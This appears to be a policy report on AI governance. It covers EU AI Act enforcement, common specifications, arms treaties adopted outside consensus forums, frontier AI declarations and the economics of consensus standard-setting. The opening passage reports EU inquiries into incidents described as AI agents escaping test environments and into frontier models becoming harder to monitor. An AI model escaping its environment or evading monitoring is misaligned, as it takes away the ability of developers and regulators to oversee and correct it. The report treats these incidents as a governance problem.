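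In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, noted that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

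On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. However, the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers risks from developing a model.

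The code is voluntary, so any fine would be based on the Act. But officials can ask signatories about their specific promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and to update a model's safety report if an incident undermines its conclusions. Without those promises, the Commission would have to argue from the Act's general duty to report without undue delay.

The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They called for more capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and for the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. Four months of enforcement have produced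 many questions but no known penalty, so it is too early to tell whether the code has made these models safer.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write technical rules itself, known as common specifications, only if it has first asked the European standards organisations for a harmonised standard and that request has failed. A request fails if no organisation accepts it, or if the standard misses the deadline, does not address fundamental rights adequately, or does not match the request. The Official Journal must also not already cite a standard for the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

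The Commission must consult an advisory forum of outside interests while it drafts common specifications. Representatives of national governments then examine the text and can block it. A company that follows the specifications gets the presumption of conformity, while one that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard on the same subject is later cited, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

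The delays in JTC 21 appear to satisfy the condition about late delivery for several standards. The other condition is harder to meet, because the Commission can reasonably expect the committee to finish eventually. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the 2026 amendment and lists postponed deadlines and new prohibitions, but no change to common specifications. The postponement gives the Commission more time to wait for standards before companies need them. CMS reported that the Commission had no plans to use Article 41 in late 2025.

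Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission has left them out of its standardisation request, so the first condition is not met. Under a separate provision of the Act, the Commission could have adopted common rules itself if the code had not been ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. The experts finished the code about three weeks before that date.

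### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, head of the consultancy Beyond Reach, want the Commission to take charge of some drafting from the start. Their proposal appears in the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

On the first track, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep writing standards meant mainly to make products work together or to guarantee minimum levels of health and safety. On the second, the Commission would preside over the drafting of common specifications for products that affect many groups in different settings, especially where people's interests conflict with the provider's or protecting those interests is politically contested. Yeung and Shaw put the AI standards on the second track because they involve rights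 such as privacy and non-discrimination.

Under Article 41, the Commission acts only after the normal process has failed. Yeung and Shaw would instead choose the track by subject at the start, before any time is lost. They also want a more open and participatory process, in which the Commission would not write the text in private.

Assigning subjects to tracks would be difficult. A standard on AI risk management covers both physical safety and fundamental rights, so companies and campaigners would have good reason to argue over which track it belongs on. Yeung and Shaw acknowledged that the criteria and procedures for this choice need further work.

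They urged the Commission to use the missed August 2025 deadline as an opportunity to issue common specifications, but the Commission left the work with JTC 21.

### NIST's zero drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public authority, handles only the first stage of drafting. Its staff gather comments, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and pass it to a standards body. The body's members then revise it and decide under their usual rules whether to adopt it. In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a zero draft on testing and evaluating AI and invited comments.

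A zero draft avoids the main objection to the EU's code because members still vote on the text, but this also means the text cannot be finished without them. Like a drafting group's text, a zero draft can help with a backlog, but members who disagree about the content can still spend years on it after NIST hands it over.

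## Voting or leaving the forum without the hold-outs

When some governments won't agree to a text, the others can take it to a body that decides by vote, usually the UN General Assembly, or start a new negotiation among states that share its aim. Since 1996, states have adopted five arms treaties in these ways, each within about fifteen months of leaving the consensus forum or starting the new process. For each treaty, some of the states that have the weapons it covers have not joined. On frontier AI, similar efforts have so far produced declarations but no treaty.

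### How the two exits work

A sponsor can bring a treaty to the General Assembly by attaching its text to a draft resolution. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote, and none has a veto. On important questions, a resolution needs two thirds of the members present and voting. If the resolution passes, the Assembly adopts the text and opens it for signature. The Assembly can also convene a separate treaty conference whose rules allow voting.

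A new process usually starts when one government invites others to take part. The host asks participants to endorse a declaration that sets the aim and a deadline, so states that reject the aim tend to stay away or attend as observers. A core group of sympathetic governments revises a draft between meetings, and a final conference adopts it. If participants can't reach consensus, the rules normally let a two-thirds majority decide.

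Either way, a hold-out can no longer stop the others from adopting a text, but it can still refuse to join the treaty.

### The case for going ahead

Under the consensus rule, a single government can prevent all the others from making promises to each other. Defenders of leaving the forum see no reason for a government to have that power, since it can always decline to join. They also expect a stronger text, because the drafters no longer have to weaken it for states that may never ratify.

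Many states that go ahead without the hold-outs hope to influence them indirectly. If most countries ban a weapon, a government that uses it may face criticism from allies, its own parliament and the companies that make the parts. Hold-outs can also change their minds. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined the treaty in 2020.

Returning to the consensus forum can undo these gains. In 2011 the United States proposed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned only older models of cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small bombs. About fifty governments opposed it, many of them already bound by a complete ban negotiated elsewhere, and the proposal failed. Supporters could argue that the big military powers would at least have destroyed their oldest stocks under the protocol.

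### Five treaties

| Treaty | Exit | From exit to adopted text | How states adopted it | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Conference on Disarmament to General Assembly | 3 weeks, August to September 1996 | 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions | Not in force |
| Landmines | New process led by Canada | Under 12 months, October 1996 to September 1997 | Without a vote | March 1999 |
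| Cluster munitions | New process led by Norway | 15 months, February 2007 to May 2008 | Without a vote | August 2010 |
| Arms trade | Consensus conference to General Assembly | 5 days, March to April 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | December 2014 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Voting conference convened by the General Assembly | Under 7 months, December 2016 to July 2017 | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | January 2021 |

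The test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty moved quickly at the end because diplomats had already written the texts. Negotiators in Geneva had worked on the test ban since January 1994, and the General Assembly had first taken up an arms trade treaty in December 2006.

The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the test ban, works by consensus. In 1996 its Dutch negotiating chair, Jaap Ramaker, replaced a heavily bracketed draft with his own text. India objected because the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for disarming and because the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification. In August India blocked the conference from adopting the text and then from sending it to New York. Australia got around this by submitting the same text to the General Assembly as its own proposal. Only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

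The landmine process grew out of disappointment with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties tightened their rules on mines in May 1996 but did not ban the weapons. In October, at the end of a meeting in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. He had consulted few of them beforehand. Austria wrote the draft, and states discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before a three-week conference in Oslo. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals a day before the conference adopted the text. In December, 122 states signed it.

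Norway followed this model in 2007, after the same convention's parties failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions. It invited governments to Oslo, where 46 promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. At the final conference in Dublin, 107 states adopted the text. US allies secured an article that lets members join military operations with states that still use the weapons, so negotiators made concessions to the largest military powers even though those powers were not part of the process.

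The General Assembly called a conference on the arms trade for July 2012 and required it to decide by consensus, as the United States wanted. On the last day the United States asked for more time, and the conference ended without a treaty. At a second conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on 28 March 2013. Supporters took the treaty text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 2 April. The United States voted in favour, while Russia, China and India abstained.

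Supporters of a treaty banning nuclear weapons skipped the consensus stage. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference under the Assembly's own voting rules. Delegates met for about four weeks in 2017, chaired by Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the one vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained.

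### Do these treaties miss the states that matter?

The main objection is that only governments with no use for a weapon give it up. The clearest example is the nuclear weapons ban, which has more than seventy parties, none of them with nuclear weapons.

The test ban treaty enters into force only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. Some negotiators had insisted on requiring all 44 ratifications so that the treaty could not take effect without the states that might test nuclear weapons. Voting in the UN General Assembly let supporters adopt the text despite India's veto, but India can still keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

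Nuclear testing has almost stopped even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. States carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996. The organisation preparing to implement the treaty counted ten from 1997 to 2025: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Its worldwide network of sensors has operated for years and detected all six North Korean tests.

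The treaty did not cause the whole decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began, and the older nuclear powers could later rely on computer simulations and data from past tests. But France and China tested until 1996 and stopped as the negotiations neared their end. The treaty probably also made it harder for governments to break the earlier moratoria. That restraint may not last, because in October 2025 US President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered testing to resume.

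The landmine treaty gives clearer evidence, because its members had large stocks of mines and have destroyed more than 55 million of them. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. The number rose above 6,000 in 2024, partly because of wars in countries such as Myanmar and Syria that had never joined the treaty.

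Some non-members changed their conduct too. The United States has not joined the treaty and its policy has shifted from one president to the next, but its forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. China told Landmine Monitor in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million mines, compared with an earlier outside estimate of 110 million. Open trade in mines between governments nearly ended. The treaty may not have caused all of these changes, since old mines also expire and armies find substitutes. Its influence is also limited, as Russia never joined and its forces have laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

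That war led to the first withdrawals. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the landmine treaty.

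The objection is strongest for the landmine treaty. The members that left had given up a weapon that the neighbour they feared was still free to use, and they withdrew when the danger grew. For a country in Finland's position, Russia's absence mattered more than the membership of all the other states. About 160 states remain in the treaty, but most of them do not face a comparable threat.

### Depth against participation

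Political scientists describe this problem as a trade-off between how much an agreement requires and how many states join. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They argued that high compliance can be misleading, because states easily keep promises that require little change. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because their members can gain more by cheating.

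On this argument, neither a long list of parties nor a good compliance record proves that a treaty works. A landlocked country with no navy can comply with a ban on submarines without changing anything it does. The Finnish and Polish withdrawals are awkward for the landmine treaty's supporters, but they suggest that the treaty was fairly deep for those two countries, since a state has little reason to leave a treaty that doesn't restrict anything it wants to do.

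In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three scholars used a formal model to study whether an agreement should include everyone from the start. Suppose five countries want to cut a pollutant by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and any group settles on its middle member's preference. All five would agree on 30 per cent, but the three keenest would agree on 40 if they started alone. They can admit the others later, as experience or cheaper technology makes a deep cut more acceptable. Adding members in this order can therefore reduce the trade-off between depth and participation.

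The landmine treaty partly followed this path, growing from 122 signatories to more than 160 parties without relaxing its ban. But the largest hold-outs did not change their preferences enough to join. Starting small also works best when the first members gain something even if nobody follows them, as countries do when they jointly clean up a shared river. A country that gives up a weapon may be worse off if a hostile neighbour keeps it.

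*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 primary studies and pooled results from the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that showed potential to improve results in those fields. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more through social pressure and changing norms than through long-term legal processes.

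None of the five arms treaties has strong enforcement, so the review gives little reason for optimism about similar treaties on AI. It offers weaker evidence on whether to leave a stalled forum, because it did not compare treaties by how states had adopted them. Studies that compare members with non-members can also understate a ban's effect if it changes the conduct of both groups, as the landmine treaty may have done. They may leave out treaties that are not in force, such as the test ban.

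### What exists on frontier AI

Governments have taken some early steps on AI like those Canada and Norway took on landmines and cluster munitions. They have issued joint statements and looked for a forum, but nobody has convened a treaty conference.

| Initiative | What existed in early December 2026 | What was still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | A statement endorsed by 22 leaders | An international institution for standards and verification |
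| Paris call | A non-binding declaration by governments and companies | A shared evaluation framework and a public repository of results |
| Technology stability board | Talks between ministers | The board itself |
| Global pact sought by the EU | Public statements and diplomatic contacts | A negotiation and a text |
| Red lines by the end of 2026 | A campaign with prominent signatories | An agreement between governments |
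| Researchers' draft treaties | Detailed texts and outlines | A mandate to negotiate them |

Finland and Norway launched their call on 21 September 2026, during the annual gathering of leaders at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has signatories from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and from the European Commission. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing models. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The statement does not define those thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France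 were not among the signatories.

The two sponsors leaned towards different forums. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Finnish President Alexander Stubb preferred a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea because of its UN connection. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the idea because they are more focused.

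A smaller forum removes a hold-out's veto only if it excludes the hold-out. The United States belongs to both the G7 and the G20, and it chairs the G20 in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that, before a ministerial meeting in September, a White House official announced that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. All the members, including China and Russia, then backed a US framework that urges them to avoid new regulators and make rules sector by sector, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The leaders were due to formally adopt the framework at their December summit.

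Germany and Canada therefore endorsed the US framework in early September, then endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call less than three weeks later. A government can support both, since an international institution need not be a domestic regulator. But the sequence suggests that many of the willing governments are not yet ready to confront Washington the way the landmine coalition did in Oslo.

### The Paris call

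French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, on 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies backed the resulting declaration at launch, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

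Official lists of signatories soon differed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. The three governments may have joined late, since the declaration was open to new signatures, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* listed them only as participants in the meeting. The French and Dutch versions of the text include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

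The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and plan to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not commit to setting one up.

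Other promises leave companies a lot of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with their existing arrangements. They will also comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so this promise can be no more demanding than those standards. According to InfoCom, the White House relies on voluntary testing before release, which limits what the promise adds for American companies at home.

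The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but doubted they would work without regulators to follow up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

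Unlike the arms treaties, the Paris call was joined by companies as well as states. The landmine treaty did not bind American forces because the US government stayed out of it, but the Paris call included promises from two of the most important American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, even without the US government. This partly answers the objection that such efforts miss those who matter. But a company can change its policy more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and Google, whose models compete with those of both developers, did not join.

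### The stability board and the global pact

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in September 2026 that the world needed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with G7 colleagues. Solomon said the board would check before release that models do what their developers intend, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The government has not published a charter, a list of members or a decision rule, so it is unclear whether the board could publish a finding that a member such as the United States opposed.

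Ten weeks later, the board was still only a proposal. On 3 December, Global News (2026) reported that Solomon wanted to "set something up very quickly" but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would definitely happen. Carney had also raised AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November. The Canadian account of their meeting mentioned stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Three civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support the board in the open letter that Uuk summarised.

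Uuk, citing the Financial Times, described a renewed EU push for a global pact after the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. European officials hoped that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Commissioner Virkkunen was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

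For now the EU seems to be trying to bring the United States in rather than going ahead without it. Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but the president conducts negotiations with other governments. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, published on 19 November 2026, after the elections, reports that Trump had just repeated his opposition. If the EU waits for the United States, the pact could stall like the forums it is meant to bypass.

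Some experts would rather build a coalition of "middle powers" without the United States or China. They discussed the idea at a June meeting in Ottawa, described in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One policy adviser conceded that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development tomorrow, and saw this as the reason to form a coalition. Another participant said some employees of leading American developers wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust the US government to.

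In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official argued that governments can act fast when they want to, as they did when they created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But the same essay describes how a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, which countries agreed on through the OECD in 2021, unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States. The middle powers' best leverage is probably access to their markets. To use it, they would have to write rules into domestic law, as the EU has done, because officials cannot enforce a declaration.

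### Red lines and treaties without a mandate

Campaigners have tried to set governments a deadline. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, has the support of more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its supporters want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits that no AI developer may cross, with strong enforcement. Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments had not adopted such limits.

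Bans on particular uses or behaviours can attract wide support because people with different views of AI may still agree on the worst outcomes. But negotiators would have to turn each ban into a rule that an inspector can check. Turning an aim such as "no loss of control" into a rule would require a test that shows when a developer has broken it. The Paris call mentions loss of control as a risk to evaluate but leaves that test to future work.

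*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, sets out draft treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a level that leading developers passed years ago. They would also place clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring, so that inspectors could look for secret training. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

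*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, makes a more conditional proposal. Developers could train models above a computing threshold only under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit the models and the developers' security, and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

Both proposals are deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because they would require leading developers to change what they do. The draft by Scher and his colleagues also depends on the two governments least likely to sign. A smaller group could adopt the text, but a ban on large training runs would do little if the countries that host most of them stayed out.

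An unofficial draft can be useful if a government adopts it as a proposal. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors wrote a model convention on nuclear weapons, with detailed provisions for dismantling and inspection, and Costa Rica circulated it at the UN. Twenty years later a Costa Rican diplomat presided over the conference that banned the weapons. The negotiators chose a much shorter text and left most of the verification details to be settled if a nuclear-armed state wanted to join.

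## Whether smaller groups finish sooner

The economic theory of consensus gives only qualified support to the common expectation that a small group will finish a text sooner. In the standard model, the length of a dispute depends on what each side would lose by giving way, not on how many people are arguing. Data from the IETF fit the model fairly well but do not compare small drafting groups with large ones.

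### Consensus as a war of attrition

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a committee with two camps as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose more the longer it lasts and which ends when one gives up. Each camp has its own text and can block the other's, and they cannot compromise or pay each other to agree. The simplest version of the model goes back to a 1988 article by Farrell and Garth Saloner.

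In that version, a camp gains *a* if the committee adopts the camp's text and a smaller amount, *b*, if it adopts the rival's. Both camps prefer either text to none. They value a gain less the later it comes, discounting it at a yearly rate *r*.

Suppose a camp is deciding whether to hold out for another week. If it gives way now, it gets *b*. If it waits, it loses *rb* to a week's discounting, but the rival may give way during that week, which would raise the camp's gain by *a* − *b*. In the symmetric equilibrium, the expected gain from waiting equals the loss, because otherwise both camps would make the same choice and each could do better by changing its plan. The rival's rate of conceding times (*a* − *b*) must therefore equal *rb*, so each camp concedes at a rate of *rb*/(*a* − *b*). Because either camp can end the dispute, it ends at twice that rate, and the expected delay is (*a* −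 *b*)/(2*rb*).

With *a* at 10 and *r* at 0.1, the results are:

| Gain if the rival's text wins (*b*) | Expected delay | Value of the dispute to each camp | Value of an immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 years | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 years | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20 years | 2 | 6 |

On average, each camp ends up no better off than if it had conceded on the first day, because the delay uses up whatever it might have won. Both would do better by tossing a coin to decide who concedes. Greater impatience (a higher *r*) does not help them either, because doubling *r* halves the length of the dispute but doubles the loss from each year of it.

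The formula does not include the number of people. If a hundred experts divide into two camps and each camp sends two of them to a smaller group, the stakes and the expected delay stay the same. To shorten the dispute, the small group has to bring *b* closer to *a*, or someone has to take away a camp's power to block. As *b* approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit, so a government that prefers no treaty to any treaty on offer has no reason to concede, however small the drafting group is.

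### What the delay can buy

In their full model, Farrell and Simcoe assume that each camp privately knows the quality of its own text and that both camps gain more from a better one. A camp with a strong text gains more by winning, so it holds out longer. The camp with the weaker text concedes first, and the committee gets the better text by waiting. The delay is almost zero if the camps have little stake in whose text wins. It is most wasteful when the stakes are high and both texts are good, because the committee waits a long time for a text only slightly better than the one it rejects.

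Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party that cannot judge quality but can end the dispute by picking a text at random. This party should wait as long as the weaker texts are dropping out quickly enough to justify the delay. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, and the discount rate is again 0.1. If the two gains are in the ratio 10 to 8, the neutral party should step in after about 18 months, and only one dispute in nine will last that long. If the ratio is 10 to 5, it should step in after about 14 months, when four disputes in nine will still be unresolved.

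The neutral party could be a government agency that accepts the committee's choice if it comes by a deadline and otherwise makes its own. The European Commission has a similar power to write common specifications when a standard is late, though it would judge the content rather than choose at random. A mediator who can only make suggestions does not fit the model, because both camps keep their veto.

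Group size can matter in one way, by affecting the number of rival texts. When there are more than two, every camp but one must give way. For the distribution of quality in Farrell and Simcoe's examples, the formula implies that choosing among four texts takes about 2.2 times as long as choosing between two. A small group that merges four proposals into two could therefore save a lot of time, even if it can't choose between those two.

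Real negotiators can also compromise. Farrell and Simcoe describe how the writers of X.25, an early data network standard, included incompatible options to satisfy companies that already had systems in use. The IETF settled its codec dispute similarly by requiring browsers to support both formats. Such a compromise leaves the losing side better off, but companies may have to build more, or their products may not work together. Diplomats can also agree on wording that each side interprets in its own way, which leaves the disagreement to whoever applies the text.

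### Commercial stakes at the IETF

The best test of the model is *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), which covers 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. The internet became commercial during those years, and companies gained more from standards that matched their own products. Simcoe measured this commercial interest by the share of organisations on a group's mailing list with commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

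Commercial groups may have had harder technical problems than academic ones, so simply comparing the two could mislead. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental papers as a control. These go through the same process as standards but don't receive the IETF's endorsement as standards, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If a slow chair or a difficult technology delays both types of document equally, the difference in how long they take should show the effect of the conflict.

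Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents, which served as controls, took 595. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the controls. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point but remained statistically significant. The effect was 12.3 days per point when he used a method that accounted for authors moving controversial drafts from one track to the other.

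Two other results fit the theory. The effect was larger for standards on applications and data transport, where technology was changing fastest and companies had more proprietary products to protect. The gap between the two types of document was also about five months wider for proposals with academic or non-profit authors. Simcoe suggested that these authors had less to trade because they could not offer a company a concession in another market. This second result is weaker, because the difference fell to three months within working groups and could have been due to chance.

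The study supports the claim that higher stakes cause longer disputes, but it provides less evidence about group size. The IETF was also growing, from 21 people at its first meeting in 1986 to more than 2,000 at a typical meeting by 2001, according to *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006), an earlier chapter by Simcoe. The control documents account for any delay from crowding that affected both types of document, but a larger crowd may have slowed the contested standards more. Simcoe did not test whether drafts from small design teams finished sooner.

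He also can't say how much of the delay was wasteful. In earlier versions of the study, he found that other documents more often cited standards that had taken longer to finish. This could be because long arguments improved those standards, or because important standards attract both more argument and more citations.

### Where the years go

A harmonised standard took an average of 6.1 years from the European Commission's request to citation, according to 2024 data in CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*. A drafting group could affect part of that time.

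| Stage | Average time | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | European Commission |
| Developing the standard | 3.1 years, or 4.4 if based on ISO or IEC work | CEN and CENELEC, with reviews by consultants who check the text against the law |
| Submitting it for citation | 0.3 years | CEN and CENELEC |
| Citing it in the Official Journal | 0.9 years | European Commission |

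Even if small groups halved the time for a standard written in Europe, the total would still be about four and a half years. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) also attributed the delays to procedural hurdles, recurring problems with draft quality, poor coordination and the growing number of requests.

European standards that do not support a law took an average of 2.6 years to develop, or 2.7 if they drew on international work. CEN and CENELEC concluded that harmonised standards take longer mainly because of the extra legal checks. That is plausible, but the presumption of conformity also gives companies more reason to fight over a harmonised standard, and the averages do not separate the two effects.

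CEN's *The default timeframe for the development of European Standards* (2017) allowed 28.5 months. Experts had eight months to write the draft and another eight to deal with comments after the enquiry, and the remaining 12.5 went to preparing documents, voting and publication. A committee could extend the schedule once, by nine months. A drafting group can shorten the sixteen months of expert work, but shortening the rest requires a change in the rules.

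ISO projects take up to 36 months by default, and as few as nine if they go straight to the enquiry ballot, according to Standards Norway's training course *Opplæringstrinn II*. But ISO counts only the time after members approve the project, so a few experts can appear very fast if they prepare most of the text beforehand.

Experience at the IEC, which writes international electrical standards, suggests that administrative time is easier to cut than negotiating time. According to its 1994 annual report, which Farrell and Simcoe cite, approval and publication time had fallen by 60 per cent, while the preparatory and technical stages took about as long as before. Farrell and Simcoe also argue that more meetings would do little to shorten a war of attrition, since they already assume in their model that the camps meet continuously.

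### When there are simply too many comments

Small groups do have a clear advantage in working through a backlog. The 1,288 comments on the EU's quality management draft would take about 215 hours at ten minutes each. A working group that met for six hours a day would need 36 days. Four small teams working in parallel could finish in nine.

At that rate, the five-day meeting in London would have had time for only about 180 comments. The meeting got through the rest because the editor had prepared answers. This divided the work much as a drafting group would, though the full working group still made the final decisions.

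Splitting up the work saves less time when comments are disputed. Suppose one comment in ten needs two hours of discussion by the whole group, and the others still need ten minutes. The total rises to about 451 hours, including 258 for the disputed comments. Four teams can share only the routine comments, so the elapsed time falls to 306 hours. That saves about a third of the time, compared with three quarters when nobody disagrees. A chair could estimate the benefit in advance by sampling the comments and counting how many need the whole group.

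### Elapsed times in the cases so far

| Case | Who wrote or settled the text | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Chair and full membership | First expert meetings in 2014 to agreed elements in September 2026 | About 12 years |
| Law of the sea | Committee chairmen, then wider negotiations | Request for a single text in 1975 to adoption in April 1982 | About 7 years |
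| EU quality management standard | Working group | Commission request in May 2023 to citation in October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Video codec | One participant, after private consultations | Chairs' proposed fallbacks in November 2013 to rough consensus in November 2014 | 1 year |
| Cancún climate texts | Conference president, helped by pairs of ministers | End of the Copenhagen conference to adoption in December 2010 | 1 year |
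| EU drafts on trustworthiness, bias and datasets | Small drafting groups, with working groups reviewing | Boards' decision in October 2025 to latest known status in July 2026 | 9 months, unfinished |
| General-purpose AI code | Thirteen appointed experts | Opening meeting in September 2024 to final text in July 2025 | Just over 9 months |
| Five arms treaties | States that voted or formed their own process | Leaving the old forum or starting the new process to adoption | 5 days to 15 months |

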